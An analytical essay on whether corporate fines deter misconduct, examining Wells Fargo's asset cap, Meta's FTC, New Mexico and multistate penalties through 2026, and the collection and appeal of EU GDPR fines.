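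Alcoa, an aluminium producer that settled bribery charges in 2014, is the clearest failure of deterrence among Atkinson's cases. Prosecutors accepted a penalty well below what the company had earned from the bribes because they thought a larger one would hurt its ability to compete, even though its shares were worth 21 times what it paid.

Atkinson's evidence explains less about the largest banks. JPMorgan could afford $13 billion, so nobody needed to reduce the sum to keep the bank in business. Prosecutors worried about the effects of criminally charging HSBC, so they showed leniency mainly by not seeking a conviction. His figures also cover only criminal fines. About 80% of federal penalties by value are purely civil, and no one records how often officials reduce those.

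### The case for leniency

Lanny Breuer, who headed the Justice Department's criminal division when it settled with HSBC, defended this caution in a 2012 speech. He said lawyers and economists often warned him that a charge would ruin a company, and that they were sometimes persuasive. He thought he had a duty to consider employees who knew nothing of the crime, and tens of thousands of jobs could be at stake in a large multinational. Arthur Andersen's employees did not get their jobs back when the Supreme Court overturned the firm's conviction.

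Leniency can also improve deterrence if companies have to report their own offences and help investigators to get it. The Justice Department began offering better terms to companies that do this in 1999, which raises the chance that a violation leads to a penalty. Suppose that one violation in five leads to a $500 million fine, so the expected penalty is $100 million. If prosecutors cut the fine to $300 million for companies that cooperate, deterrence improves as long as the chance of a penalty rises above one in three.

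But this argument justifies a discount for banks that cooperate, not for banks that are large. The fear of collapse is also a better argument against convicting a bank than against fining it heavily. Arthur Andersen closed because it could not keep its clients, and the size of its fine had little to do with the closure. Shareholders bear most of a fine, and a solvent company can borrow, issue new shares or pay in instalments. Atkinson found plenty of research showing that financial distress leads to job losses, but no systematic evidence that fines do.

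A bank can survive a criminal conviction. Credit Suisse and BNP Paribas both pleaded guilty to American criminal charges in 2014, and both kept their licences to operate in the United States, though BNP Paribas paid almost $9 billion. If prosecutors spare large banks because they assume a conviction would destroy them, they also give banks a reason to become large.

### Wells Fargo and the limit on growth

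Wells Fargo is a useful contrast because regulators fined it repeatedly and then restricted its business. In 2011 the US Federal Reserve fined it $85 million after sales staff under pressure to meet quotas pushed borrowers into expensive loans. From 2011 to 2015, employees under similar pressure opened as many as two million accounts without customers' permission. Complaints went directly to the office of the chief executive, John Stumpf, who told the Senate in 2016 that the bank had dismissed 5,300 people. That September, regulators and the city of Los Angeles imposed $185 million in penalties, about three days' profit.

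In February 2018 the Federal Reserve barred Wells Fargo from growing beyond the $1.95 trillion in assets it held at the end of 2017. The cap would stay until the bank had fixed its management and risk controls. The bank expected this to take about a year, but the Federal Reserve did not lift the cap until June 2025.

Comparing Wells Fargo with Bank of America gives a rough estimate of the cost. Bank of America's assets grew from about $2.3 trillion at the end of 2017 to $3.3 trillion at the end of 2024. If Wells Fargo had grown steadily at the same pace, it would have held about $420 billion more in assets on average over those seven years. Such banks earn up to about 1% a year on their assets, and probably less on additional ones. At an annual return of 0.5% to 1%, the lost profit totals $15 billion to $30 billion.

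Investors' first reaction suggests a cost near the lower end of the range. On the first trading day after the announcement, Wells Fargo's shares fell about five percentage points more than the market, a loss of about $16 billion. The true cost may be lower still, because a bank with a damaged reputation might have grown slowly anyway, and shareholders received some of the unused capital through share buybacks.

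The main settlements over Wells Fargo's treatment of customers came to about $8 billion between 2016 and 2022, including compensation. The cap probably cost the bank two to four times that total, and far more than the $185 million settlement that preceded it. The cap also gave Wells Fargo a continuing financial reason to repair its controls, since each month of delay meant another month of lost growth, whereas a bank that has already paid a fine saves nothing by improving.

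The evidence that the cap changed the bank's conduct is mixed. Wells Fargo replaced several directors and hired a chief executive from outside, and regulators gradually withdrew most of their other orders against it. But in 2021, more than three years into the cap, a regulator fined it $250 million for failing to fix problems in its mortgage business. In 2022 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau ordered it to pay $3.7 billion over wrongful car repossessions, improper fees and other abuses, some of which had continued under the cap. The Federal Reserve lifted the cap because it judged that the bank's controls had improved, which is weaker evidence than a measured fall in harm to customers. New managers and pressure from other regulators may account for part of the improvement, and there is no other bank under a similar cap to compare it with.

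## Facebook's privacy penalties, 2012–2026

Regulators fined Wells Fargo several times before restricting its growth. With Facebook, which renamed itself Meta in 2021, American authorities have mostly relied on larger and larger penalties. The company paid nothing under its first federal privacy order, in 2012. In 2019 it paid $5 billion to settle charges that it had broken that order, and in October 2026 a judge in New Mexico ordered it to pay $25 billion.

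### The 2012 order

In December 2009 Facebook changed its website so that some information users had marked as private, such as their friend lists, became public. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main American consumer protection agency, accused the company of deceiving users about this and several other practices. In one of those practices, which became very important later, Facebook let users restrict a post to friends but still let the apps those friends used collect it. Facebook agreed to settle in 2011, and the FTC made the order final in August 2012.

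The order was to last twenty years. It barred Facebook from misrepresenting how much control users had over their information, and required the company to get their express consent before sharing data more widely than their settings allowed. Facebook also had to run a privacy programme and have an outside assessor check it every two years.

There was no fine because the FTC generally can't seek one for a first unfair or deceptive practice. It can seek one from a company that breaks an existing order, and in 2012 the maximum was $16,000 per violation. For a first violation, F in the deterrence condition was therefore close to zero. A company could deceive its users until the FTC caught it, keep the profits, and face a fine only if it continued.

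### Cambridge Analytica and the $5 billion settlement

In 2014 Aleksandr Kogan, a researcher at Cambridge University, collected data through a personality quiz on Facebook. About 270,000 people installed the app. At the time, Facebook also let apps gather information about users' friends, so the quiz reached roughly 87 million profiles, as Schuettler (2026) reports in *Meta ordered to pay New Mexico $25 billion for deceiving users*. Kogan passed the data to Cambridge Analytica, a political consulting firm that later worked for Donald Trump's 2016 campaign.

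A newspaper reported part of this in December 2015. Facebook asked the firm to delete the data but did not tell the affected users. The scandal broke only in March 2018, when a former employee of the firm spoke to journalists. In the meantime, the accountants assessing Facebook's privacy programme had told the FTC that its controls were working. The 2012 order had therefore done little to make detection more likely.

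The FTC then charged Facebook with violating the order, mainly by misleading users about what their friends' apps could collect. In July 2019 the company agreed to pay $5 billion, about 9% of its 2018 revenue and 23% of its 2018 profit. The penalty was nearly twenty times the largest previous privacy penalty anywhere. The FTC's largest previous penalty for violating a privacy order was the $22.5 million Google paid in 2012.

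In April 2019, Facebook told investors to expect a loss of $3 billion to $5 billion. When news of the $5 billion fine leaked on 12 July, its shares rose 1.8%, adding about $10 billion to its market value, twice the fine. Critics took the rise as proof that the penalty was too small, but investors already expected a fine of about this size, so they mostly learned from the leak that the matter would soon be over.

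Three of the five commissioners voted for the settlement. They argued that a court would probably have awarded less, and only after years of litigation, and that the settlement also required changes to how Facebook was run. The board had to set up an independent privacy committee, and Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, could not dismiss the company's new privacy compliance officers on his own. He and those officers had to certify every quarter that the company was complying, and they faced personal penalties if they certified falsely. Facebook also had to review the privacy risks of each new product before launching it.

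The other two commissioners, Rohit Chopra and Rebecca Slaughter, dissented. Chopra argued that the settlement did not change Facebook's business model, so the company would still earn more by collecting more data. He also objected that the FTC had not established how much Facebook gained from the violations, so it could not know whether the $5 billion penalty exceeded that gain.

Facebook's profits from 2012 to 2018 came to about $56 billion. If more than about 9% of that came from breaking the order, the gain was larger than the fine, even for a company that was certain to be caught. If Facebook had thought it had a one-in-three chance of being caught, the gain would have exceeded the expected fine at anything above about 3% of profits. Some of the gain may also have come later, because access to friends' data attracted app developers, and their apps attracted users. These figures don't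 prove that the violations were profitable, but the majority did not show that they were unprofitable.

The dissenters also objected that the settlement released Facebook's officers and directors, as well as the company, from claims that they had broken the 2012 order before June 2019, including violations the FTC did not yet know about. Slaughter would have sued both Facebook and Zuckerberg. The majority pointed to the new certificates, but those put executives at risk only for future conduct.

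Some shareholders later sued in Delaware, alleging that Facebook's lawyers had put its maximum exposure at about $105 million and that the board agreed to pay billions more to keep Zuckerberg out of the FTC's case. The directors denied wrongdoing and settled in 2025, so no court decided whether the allegations were true. If they were, shareholders paid most of the $5 billion to protect the person who controlled the company, and the fine did little to deter him.

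### The FTC's second accusation

In May 2023 the FTC accused Meta of breaking its privacy commitments again. It alleged that Meta had misled parents about whom their children could contact through its Messenger Kids app, and had misrepresented how much user data some app developers could still obtain. An outside assessor had also found gaps in the privacy programme that the 2019 settlement required. Some of the alleged conduct predated the settlement, so the assessor's findings are better evidence of whether the $5 billion fine changed the company.

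This time the FTC proposed restrictions instead of another fine. It sought to bar Meta from profiting from the data of users under 18, and from launching new products until the assessor confirmed that the privacy programme met the order's requirements. Such limits could cost a company that depends on advertising more than another fine would. Meta argued that the FTC had no power to rewrite a settlement on its own. Two federal judges refused to halt the proceeding, but the FTC had not made a final decision by the start of 2025.

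States were meanwhile bringing their own cases. In 2024 Texas won a $1.4 billion settlement over Meta's use of Texans' biometric data without the required permission. This was then the largest settlement any state had won on its own, according to Legal Newsline's *Texas secures $1.4 billion settlement with Meta over biometric data capture* (2024).

### How New Mexico reached $25 billion

New Mexico sued Facebook in 2021 and, unlike the states that settled over Cambridge Analytica, took its case to a jury. The jurors considered 29 statements by the company and its leaders about privacy, hate speech and misinformation, and in September 2026 found 26 of them misleading. Many came from Zuckerberg or Sheryl Sandberg, his former deputy. One was Zuckerberg's assurance to users, in a 2010 newspaper article, that they controlled how Facebook shared their information.

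*'No corporation is too powerful'* (Hendricks, 2026) describes some of the evidence Judge Francis Mathew relied on. Facebook continued to make promises that employees had warned it could not keep. After the Cambridge Analytica scandal, it promised to tell users when apps had misused their data, but notified them about only two apps out of thousands. Apps linked to misuse had accessed the data of at least 1.1 million New Mexicans.

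New Mexico law sets a penalty of up to $5,000 per violation for wilful deception. According to The Dispute Index's *Meta disputes New Mexico's $25 billion Facebook penalty* (2026), the jury found 43,899,720 wilful deceptive practices, plus five violations of a separate ban on unconscionable practices. The jury reached the larger number by multiplying the number of misleading statements by their potential audience in the state. *Meta has strong chance of getting $25 billion New Mexico penalty slashed* (Knauth and Jones, 2026) reports that New Mexico had 2.1 million residents in 2020, of whom 1.4 million actively used Facebook. For some statements the audience was Facebook's users, and for others it was every resident. If 15 statements reached all users and 11 reached all residents, for example, the total would be 44.1 million, close to the jury's figure.

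The choice of what to count matters far more than the $5,000 maximum:

| What counts as one violation | Number of violations | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Each misleading statement | 26 | $130,000 |
| Each Facebook user in the state | 1.4 million | $7 billion |
| Each resident of the state | 2.1 million | $10.5 billion |
| Each statement, for each person in its potential audience | 43.9 million | $219.5 billion |

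Mathew held that the full $219.5 billion was warranted but ordered Meta to pay $25 billion, or about $570 per violation. The state had asked for $35 billion to $40 billion, and Meta had argued for no more than $3.45 billion.

Meta's main objection is that New Mexico never proved that anyone in the state saw the statements, relied on them or suffered harm. Peter Ormerod, a law professor whom Knauth and Jones interviewed, thought this was the weakest part of the judgment. Another law professor they interviewed, Eric Goldman, thought the total involved a lot of double counting and asked how often one company could dupe the same person. His objection has some force, because the order works out at about $12,000 per resident, while counting each resident once would have limited the penalty to $5,000 each. Someone Facebook misled about privacy also probably lost less from the tenth misleading statement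 than from the first.

The narrower methods also have problems. Nobody can establish which New Mexicans read a newspaper article in 2010, so requiring proof of each reader would make mass deception very hard to penalise. Counting only the statements would make the maximum penalty trivial. Multiplying by the audience produces a crude harm-based fine, because the penalty grows with the number of people a company may have misled. It does not account for what the company gained or how likely it was to be caught.

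Hendricks reports that 46 other states and two territories settled their Cambridge Analytica claims in the summer of 2026 for $459 million in total. New Mexico's judgment is more than fifty times that sum, though its case also covered statements about hate speech and misinformation. A company estimating its penalty in 2014 would have had to allow for both outcomes and for the chance that its conduct would never be discovered.

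### The appeal and its cost

Meta said it was confident of winning on appeal, and the lawyers who spoke to Knauth and Jones expected it to challenge both the verdict and the penalty. New Mexico's attorney general, Raúl Torrez, thought an appeal could take three or four years. Mathew has yet to decide whether to impose an injunction, which could include the independent monitor the state wants.

Delay usually makes a penalty cheaper, but this judgment carries interest of 15% a year, or about $10.3 million a day. Simple interest would add $15 billion over four years. If Meta could earn 5% a year on the money in the meantime, losing the appeal after four years would cost it about $10 billion more than paying at once. If the courts instead cut the penalty to $3.45 billion and applied the same interest rate to it, Meta would save about $24.5 billion. On these assumptions, an appeal is worthwhile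 if Meta puts its chance of such a cut above about 29%, and its appeal does not look weak.

### Constitutional limits on penalties

Meta argues that a penalty in the billions could violate two protections in the US Constitution. The first is the Eighth Amendment's ban on excessive fines. In *United States v. Bajakajian* (1998), the government sought to keep all of the $357,144 in lawfully owned cash that a man had tried to take out of the country without declaring it. The Supreme Court held that a fine is unconstitutional if it is grossly disproportionate to the gravity of the offence. It ruled that this one was, because the man had done little harm and the sentencing guidelines set a maximum fine of $5,000. In 2019 the Court confirmed that the ban also applies to the states. It has never decided whether the ban protects companies, although some lower courts have held that it does.

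The second protection is due process, which limits arbitrary punishment. The Supreme Court relied on it in 1996 and 2003 to restrict punitive damages, long after the *Grimshaw* jury had awarded $125 million against Ford. The Court said that few punitive awards above nine times the victim's compensation would be acceptable, and that a defendant's wealth cannot justify an otherwise unconstitutional award.

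Courts have traditionally been more willing to uphold penalties set by statute. In 1919, the Supreme Court upheld a $75 penalty against an Arkansas railway that had overcharged passengers by 66 cents, less than a hundredth of the penalty. The Court would intervene only if a penalty was wholly out of proportion to the offence and obviously unreasonable. The legislature had set the amount in advance, so the railway knew what it risked. The law professor Daryl Lim similarly told Knauth and Jones that a very large total is not automatically unlawful, because New Mexico's law provides for a penalty for every wilful violation.

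The appeal may depend largely on whether the judges consider the $570 or the $25 billion total. Courts have disagreed in comparable cases. In 2019 Colorado's supreme court considered a motel that owed $841,200 in daily fines for failing to insure its workers, and held that the test applied to each day's fine, not the total. In 2022 a federal appeal court considered a marketing company that owed $925 million for 1.85 million illegal phone calls, at $500 a call. It held that the total could be unconstitutional even if $500 was a fair penalty for one call, and told the trial judge to reconsider.

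Both protections compare the penalty with the seriousness of the offence and the harm it did, not with the amount needed to deter it. To deter, a fine has to exceed the gain from the offence divided by the chance of being caught. A fine that large may be hard to defend in court when a company makes a small profit from each of many millions of people and none of them can prove much harm.

### Why the share price proves little

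Meta's revenue in 2025 was $201 billion (Ortutay, 2026, *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial*), and its profit was about $60 billion. The New Mexico judgment is about 12% of that revenue and 42% of that profit, but only 1.4% of Meta's market value, which Schuettler puts at $1.8 trillion. A campaigner she quotes called the judgment "a drop in the bucket".

Meta's shares traded about 2% higher after the announcement, but this is weak evidence that investors thought the penalty trivial. The rise was worth about $36 billion, more than the whole penalty. Even if investors had expected Meta to pay in full, that would have moved the price by 1.4%, and large technology shares often move that much in a day for other reasons. Meta was also due to publish its quarterly results that evening, so traders may have been betting on those.

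Investors' expectations also matter. They had known about the verdict for almost four weeks, and the state had asked for up to $40 billion, so an order for $25 billion may have come as a relief. Many probably also expected an appeal court to reduce it. Isolating the announcement's effect would require comparing Meta's shares with those of similar companies that day and estimating what investors had already priced in. Even then, the result would show only what owners expected to lose in 2026, not whether Facebook had gained more than that from misleading its users since 2010.

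### The multistate settlement of August 2026

Two months before the New Mexico judgment, Meta had settled with most of the other states in a separate dispute about children. According to the *Joint Motion to Enter Consent Judgment* (2026), filed in the US District Court for the Northern District of California, the states alleged that Meta had designed Facebook and Instagram to hook young people, misled the public about the dangers, and collected data on children under 13 in breach of federal law. Meta denied this. The two sides had negotiated for more than two years and settled in the second week of a trial in Oakland. Meta had warned in a court filing that penalties could reach $1.4 trillion, though legal experts told Ortutay that such a sum was unlikely, if not impossible.

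News reports give the value of the settlement as anything from $16.7 billion to $18 billion. The court papers, which PPC Land's *Meta blocks teens from Facebook and Instagram after two hours a day* (2026) sets out in detail, explain most of the difference:

| Payment | Amount |
|---|---|
| Ten guaranteed instalments | $11,657 million |
| Ten instalments that depend on Meta's rivals | $5,024 million |
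| Settlement of other states' Cambridge Analytica claims | $459 million |
| States' investigation and legal costs | $75 million |
| **Maximum total** | **$17,215 million** |

About $12.2 billion of the settlement is guaranteed. State officials announced up to $17.1 billion, which matches the total without the $75 million for costs. The lowest figure, $16.68 billion, covers only the two sets of instalments. JURIST's *Meta agrees to court-enforced limits on teen social media use* (2026) gives roughly $18 billion because it adds a separate settlement with Texas worth more than $1 billion. Meta's own figure probably includes the Texas settlement too.

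The first guaranteed instalment was due by 26 September 2026, and the rest are due each January from 2027 to 2035. Each is about $1.17 billion, roughly a week's profit for Meta at its 2025 rate. The delay reduces the effective cost. Tax relief may reduce it further, because the states must report at least half of the money as restitution, which American companies can usually deduct from taxable income.

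The penalties look less dramatic next to the company's growth. The table compares the largest with Meta's revenue and profit in the previous year.

| | Headline penalty | Share of revenue | Share of profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| FTC, 2019 | $5 billion | 9% | 23% |
| Texas biometric data, 2024 | $1.4 billion | 1% | 4% |
| Multistate settlement, 2026, guaranteed part | $12.2 billion | 6% | 20% |
| New Mexico, 2026, before any appeal | $25 billion | 12% | 42% |

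The guaranteed part of the multistate settlement is more than twice the 2019 penalty in dollars, but smaller as a share of revenue or profit. Only the New Mexico judgment exceeds the 2019 penalty on every measure, and Meta has not yet paid it. New Mexico also won a separate child safety case in 2026, which cost Meta $942 million, a small fraction of its annual profit (Fortune, 2026).

As with HSBC, these figures do not show that each penalty failed to deter the next violation. The statements in the New Mexico privacy case date from 2010 to 2021, so most came before Facebook had paid the FTC anything. The children's case concerned different conduct, some of which also began before 2019.

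### Limits on teenagers' use

The settlement's product changes may matter more than the money. The California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (2026) lists the main ones. By default, teenagers can use Meta's apps for two hours a day and not at all between midnight and 6am, and only a parent can lift these limits. Meta must also silence most notifications at night and during school hours, hide like counts from teenagers, and ban filters that imitate cosmetic surgery. It must do more to identify users under 18 and remove children under 13.

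Meta earns money from the time people spend on its apps, so a limit on that time directly reduces the gain from the disputed conduct. But messages and videos of at least 22 minutes do not count towards the two-hour limit. *What's in Meta's Teen Social Media Settlement* (Bansal and Hendrix, 2026) reports further criticisms. The apps can keep infinite scroll, which loads new posts for as long as the user keeps scrolling. An independent auditor will have access to Meta's staff and internal data, and Meta must produce a plan to correct any serious weakness the auditor finds, but the auditor's recommendations are not binding. The states apparently have to keep the audit reports confidential, so the public may never see them.

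The $5 billion in conditional instalments is due only if Snap, TikTok and YouTube all come under equivalent limits, through a settlement, a new law or a voluntary change certified by an auditor. The most profitable of the three must also owe the states comparable sums. If the companies meet the conditions on time limits, Meta's own limits tighten to one hour a day on each app, with a block from 10pm to 7am.

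Meta has a commercial reason to want its competitors to face the same restrictions. If only Meta limits teenagers' use, some of them will spend the time on a rival's app, and the rival will earn the advertising revenue. The 1998 settlement between the states and American tobacco companies addressed the same problem by letting the companies pay less if they lost market share to competitors that had not signed, as Gioino (2026) explains in *Don't praise Meta 'for what the court orders them to do'*. Meta instead pays $5 billion more once its competitors face the same restrictions, which gives the states a financial reason to pursue them. If the states do not succeed within ten years, Meta keeps the money and the stricter limits never take effect.

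## Fines under the EU's data protection law

Ireland's privacy regulator has fined Meta about €2.85 billion since 2021, of which Meta has so far paid €17 million. It imposed the fines under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU law on personal data that took effect on 25 May 2018. Unlike the law the FTC enforces, the GDPR lets regulators fine a company heavily for its first violation.

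A company deals mainly with the regulator of the country where it has its European headquarters. For many large technology companies that is Ireland's Data Protection Commission, which imposed eight of the ten largest GDPR fines, according to RTÉ's *Ireland remains Europe's top data enforcer with €4bn total fines issued*. Regulators from other countries can object to its draft decisions. If the regulators cannot agree, the European Data Protection Board, on which they all sit, decides.

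### How regulators calculate a fine

The GDPR caps fines at two levels, both tied to turnover, a design the EU later reused in its AI Act. The maximum is €10 million or 2% of the previous year's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, for breaches of mainly organisational duties, such as keeping data secure. It rises to €20 million or 4%, again whichever is higher, for breaches of the law's basic principles, of people's rights or of the rules on sending data abroad, and for defying a regulator's order.

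In 2023 the board adopted a common method for setting fines below these caps. The regulator first decides which violations to count together. It then picks a starting amount of up to 10% of the cap for a minor violation, 10% to 20% for a moderate one and 20% to 100% for a serious one. For a company with a turnover of €100 billion and a 4% cap, the starting amount for a serious violation is between €800 million and €4 billion. It can be much lower for companies with a turnover below €500 million. The regulator next adjusts the amount for factors such as earlier violations, cooperation and any profit from the violation, and checks it against the cap. Finally, it considers whether the fine is effective, proportionate and dissuasive.

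At this last stage the regulator may apply what the board calls a deterrence multiplier. The regulator chooses the multiplier's size freely and need not estimate the chance of detection, so this is not the 1/p of Becker's theory, where p is that chance.

The method for setting fines starts from revenue, and the gain from the violation is only one of many factors. The maximum fine can also be lower than the gain, because it is a share of one year's turnover and many violations last longer than a year. If a practice adds 1% of turnover to profits every year for five years, the company gains 5% of a year's turnover, which is more than it would lose to the maximum fine even if detection were certain.

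The Irish regulator fined Meta €390 million at the end of 2022 for showing personalised advertisements without a valid legal basis. The European Data Protection Board had asked the regulator to find out whether it could estimate Meta's financial benefit, but the regulator said it could not. The campaign group noyb, which had brought the complaints, put Meta's EU advertising revenue over the period at roughly €72 billion. Meta could have earned most of that lawfully by selling other advertisements. But if the unlawful targeting added profit equal to more than about 0.5% of that revenue, Meta gained more than it was fined.

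### Fault and the size of the group

Two rulings by the EU's Court of Justice affect these calculations. The first, in December 2023, concerned Deutsche Wohnen, a German property company that Berlin's regulator had fined €14.5 million for keeping tenants' data too long. The court held that a regulator may fine a company only if it broke the law intentionally or negligently. This standard is fairly easy to meet, because a company is negligent if it could not have been unaware that its conduct was unlawful, and the regulator does not have to identify a guilty employee or prove that managers knew.

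The second ruling, in February 2025, concerned ILVA, a Danish furniture chain that had kept data on at least 350,000 former customers. Prosecutors had asked for a fine of 1.5 million kroner (about €200,000), but a lower court considered only ILVA's own turnover and imposed 100,000 kroner. The Court of Justice held that the cap depends on the turnover of the whole economic unit, which can include a parent company and its other businesses. A multinational therefore can't lower its cap by running its European operations through a small subsidiary. The ruling raises the maximum, but the fine must still be proportionate to the violation.

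The Court of Justice's ruling on fault led an appeal court to annul Luxembourg's largest fine in March 2026. The country's regulator, the CNPD, had fined Amazon €746 million in 2021 over personalised advertising. The appeal court agreed that Amazon had broken the law. PPC Land's *Why Amazon no longer has to pay its €746m GDPR fine* (2026) explains that the CNPD had never considered whether Amazon was negligent, and had treated a fine as automatic after a violation, without weighing other measures. The Court of Justice first spelled out the requirement to establish fault two years after the fine, but the requirement still applied because the court's rulings clarify what the law has always meant.

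Other fines from before December 2023 could be overturned in the same way, but Ireland's seem less likely to be. In the case that led to the largest Irish fine, the board had already concluded that Meta was at least highly negligent.

### The largest fines

The table lists the five largest GDPR fines. The percentages treat each decision as a single fine under a 4% cap, and use the parent company's turnover in the year before the decision, converted to euros. TikTok's parent, ByteDance, does not publish full accounts, so its figure relies on press reports of about $155 billion in revenue.

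| | Fine | Share of turnover | Share of cap | Time to decision | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta, transfers to the US, 2023 | €1.2 billion | 1.1% | 27% | Almost 10 years from first complaint | Under appeal |
| Amazon, advertising, 2021 | €746 million | 0.22% | 6% | 3 years from complaint | Annulled, new decision pending |
| TikTok, transfers to China, 2025 | €530 million | 0.4% | 9% | 3½ years from start of inquiry | Breach upheld, fine undecided |
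| Meta, children's data on Instagram, 2022 | €405 million | 0.4% | 10% | 2 years from start of inquiry | Under appeal |
| Google, location data, 2026 | €403 million | 0.11% | 3% | Almost 8 years from complaints | Under appeal |

None of the companies was fined close to the maximum. Even Meta's €1.2 billion fine equaled about three weeks of its 2022 profit. The Irish regulator had proposed ordering Meta to stop the transfers without fining it, but the board overruled the regulator and told it to start from at least 20% of the maximum. The final fine was not far above that level.

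The Google fine took the longest to arrive after the GDPR came into force. Consumer groups complained in 2018, and the Data Protection Commission opened its inquiry in February 2020. The inquiry covered Google's handling of location data from May 2018 to February 2020, and the commission announced its decision in September 2026 (Data Protection Commission, 2026). Google challenged the fine in court within two months (The Irish Times, *Google challenges €403m fine over processing of user location data*, 2026).

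### What Ireland has collected

Ireland's regulator has published a list, Data Protection Commission's *Fines*, with the status of each one. In April 2026 the total was €4.04 billion, which breaks down as follows:

| Status | Amount | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
| Under appeal | €4,018 million | 99.5% |
| Collected | €20.1 million | 0.5% |
| Awaiting confirmation by a court | €0.1 million | less than 0.01% |

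Meta paid €17 million of the €20.1 million collected, for a 2022 fine. Most of the others who paid were Irish public bodies and small or medium-sized organisations, whose fines were far below €1 million. Technology companies have appealed against every fine above €17 million. By September, total fines had risen to about €4.5 billion, but the amount paid was still barely €20 million, according to The Irish Times' *Why it may take years for Google to pay* (2026).

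The regulator has collected little of this money because almost none of it is due yet. In Ireland a fine becomes payable only after a court confirms it. The regulator cannot collect it during an appeal, and appeals are slow. WhatsApp, which Meta owns, has been contesting a €225 million fine since 2021, partly because it also challenged the board's instructions in the EU's own courts. LinkedIn received a €310 million fine in October 2024, and two years later the two sides were still arguing about preliminary issues, which had reached the Supreme Court, according to The Irish Times' *Supreme Court to hear appeal on preliminary issues arising in LinkedIn challenge* (2026).

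No fine on the Irish list is marked as cancelled or written off, and at least one company seems to expect to pay. The Irish Times' *TikTok’s Irish arm cuts headcount by 600 as legal provisions rise* (2026) reports that TikTok's Irish arm has set aside more than €900 million for legal cases. Its two Irish fines total €875 million. Accounting rules generally require a company to set money aside when it will probably have to pay, though some of this money may be for other disputes.

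Delay still lowers the real cost of a fine. If TikTok owes no interest on its €530 million fine and can earn 5% a year on the money, each year of appeal earns it about €26 million, probably much more than it spends on lawyers. If Google's appeal takes as long as Amazon's and fails, Google will pay in 2031 for conduct that the regulator examined up to early 2020. At the same 5%, the fine would cost Google about 40% less than if it had paid in 2020. In New Mexico, by contrast, Meta's penalty grows by 15% a year during the appeal.

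Winning an appeal saves a company far more than using one to delay payment. Amazon's €746 million fine is the largest that a regulator has lost on appeal, at least for now. In August 2026 the head of the CNPD told RTL Lëtzebuerg that it was working on a new decision with the other EU regulators, but that it was too early to give the timing or outcome (*No Annulatioun vu 746 Milliounen Euro Strof*, 2026). France's highest administrative court also cut a separate fine on an Amazon company from €32 million to €15 million in December 2025. A company that sees a one-in-three chance of having a €1 billion fine annulled, and expects to save 20% of it through delay, would value the fine at only about €530 million on the day it is announced.

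### Orders to change the business

Regulators usually combine a fine with an order to change the unlawful practice. The Irish regulator gave TikTok six months to make its handling of European data lawful or stop transferring the data to China, where some staff could view it remotely. TikTok told the High Court that the order would cost it $3 billion, according to The Irish Times' *TikTok challenge to DPC privacy breach finding opens before High Court* (2026). That is about five times the fine.

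TikTok had a reason to give a high estimate because it was asking the court to suspend the order. In the High Court case *Tiktok Technology Limited & Anor v Data Protection Commission* (2025), it argued that it could not recover most of the loss even if it won its appeal. The regulator replied that waiting would endanger the rights of 159 million monthly users. The judge suspended the order in November 2025. The regulator took the dispute to the Supreme Court, which agreed with the judge in April 2026, RTÉ reported.

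In June the High Court upheld the finding that TikTok had broken the law, but set aside the order restricting its data transfers. *The TikTok decision* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Arthur Cox, says the court set the order aside because the regulator had refused to consider an expert opinion on Chinese law and had not explained why TikTok's new data protections did not justify a different order. The regulator must now decide again whether to restrict the transfers, and its chair told Halpin, in *Irish regulator reconsidering TikTok data-transfer ban after court ruling*, that TikTok can appeal against any new order. The fine is still undecided too. In July the High Court referred four questions about the GDPR's rules on fines to the Court of Justice, according to Digital Policy Alert's *High Court grants TikTok leave to challenge EUR 530 million GDPR fine*.

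TikTok therefore fought the order in two courts before the appeal was decided. It did not have to do the same for the fine, because an appeal automatically postpones an Irish fine but not an order. The estimated costs are better evidence than this difference in effort that the order mattered more. Stanciuc (2026), in *Irish court tells regulator to reconsider TikTok’s China data-transfer ban*, also judged that TikTok's commercial concern was the transfers.

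Meta's €1.2 billion fine came with an order to stop sending European users' data to the United States within about five months. Meta had warned investors in 2022 that without a legal way to transfer data it would probably have to withdraw Facebook and Instagram from Europe, which would have cost it far more than the fine. In July 2023, before the deadline, the EU and the United States put a new transfer agreement into effect. Meta could then continue the transfers, and only the fine and the past violation remained in dispute.

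More recently, Meta went to court before the regulator had made a final decision. The case began in 2018 with one person's complaint about access to their data. The regulator's draft decision included a possible fine of up to €430 million and orders that would affect Meta's general practices. In May 2026 a judge rejected Meta's challenge and confirmed that a single complaint can lead to orders this broad, according to The Irish Times' *Meta loses High Court challenge to possible €430m fine* (2026).

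Orders are easier to evade when a company can change its legal argument instead of its product. After the €390 million fine over advertising, Meta kept showing the same kind of advertisements but justified the targeting by claiming a "legitimate interest" instead of citing its contract with users. It did not announce that it would ask for consent until the Court of Justice had rejected the new argument and Norway's regulator had threatened it with daily fines. Users who refused consent had to pay for a subscription, so the dispute continued.

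Amazon changed its practice without having paid the fine. By January 2026 it was asking users for consent to personalised advertising, which the CNPD (2026) counts as a success for its order. The order had carried a penalty of €746,000 for each day of non-compliance, but a judge suspended it in December 2021 because its terms were unclear. The regulator's action may have helped, but another EU law, the Digital Markets Act, has also required Amazon to get consent for combining users' data for advertising since March 2024.

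### Did companies change what they do with data?

Economists have mostly studied the introduction of the GDPR itself, by comparing how companies changed after May 2018 with how less affected companies changed. In *Privacy and Market Concentration*, published in 2023, Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg tracked the outside technology suppliers, such as advertising and analytics companies, that more than 27,000 leading websites used. These suppliers often receive data about a site's visitors. In the week after the law took effect, websites used 15% fewer of them for EU visitors. By the end of 2018 the overall drop had disappeared, but websites were still using fewer advertising suppliers, which regulators were watching most closely.

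This pattern fits the deterrence condition. Companies may have feared large fines in May, seen none by December, and lowered their estimate of p. But websites also add suppliers for commercial reasons, and they may have returned to some after improving their consent notices. The websites dropped small suppliers more readily than large ones, so Google and Facebook gained market share as the market shrank.

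*Data, Privacy Laws and Firm Production*, a 2024 working paper by Demirer, Jiménez Hernández, Li and Peng, found a more lasting effect. It used seven years of records from a large cloud-computing provider to compare European companies with similar American ones. Two years after the GDPR took effect, the European companies were storing 26% less data and doing 15% less computing than they otherwise would have. This is stronger evidence than a change in a privacy notice because it measures what companies stored and processed. But the records do not show whether the missing data was personal, or whether companies moved some of it elsewhere.

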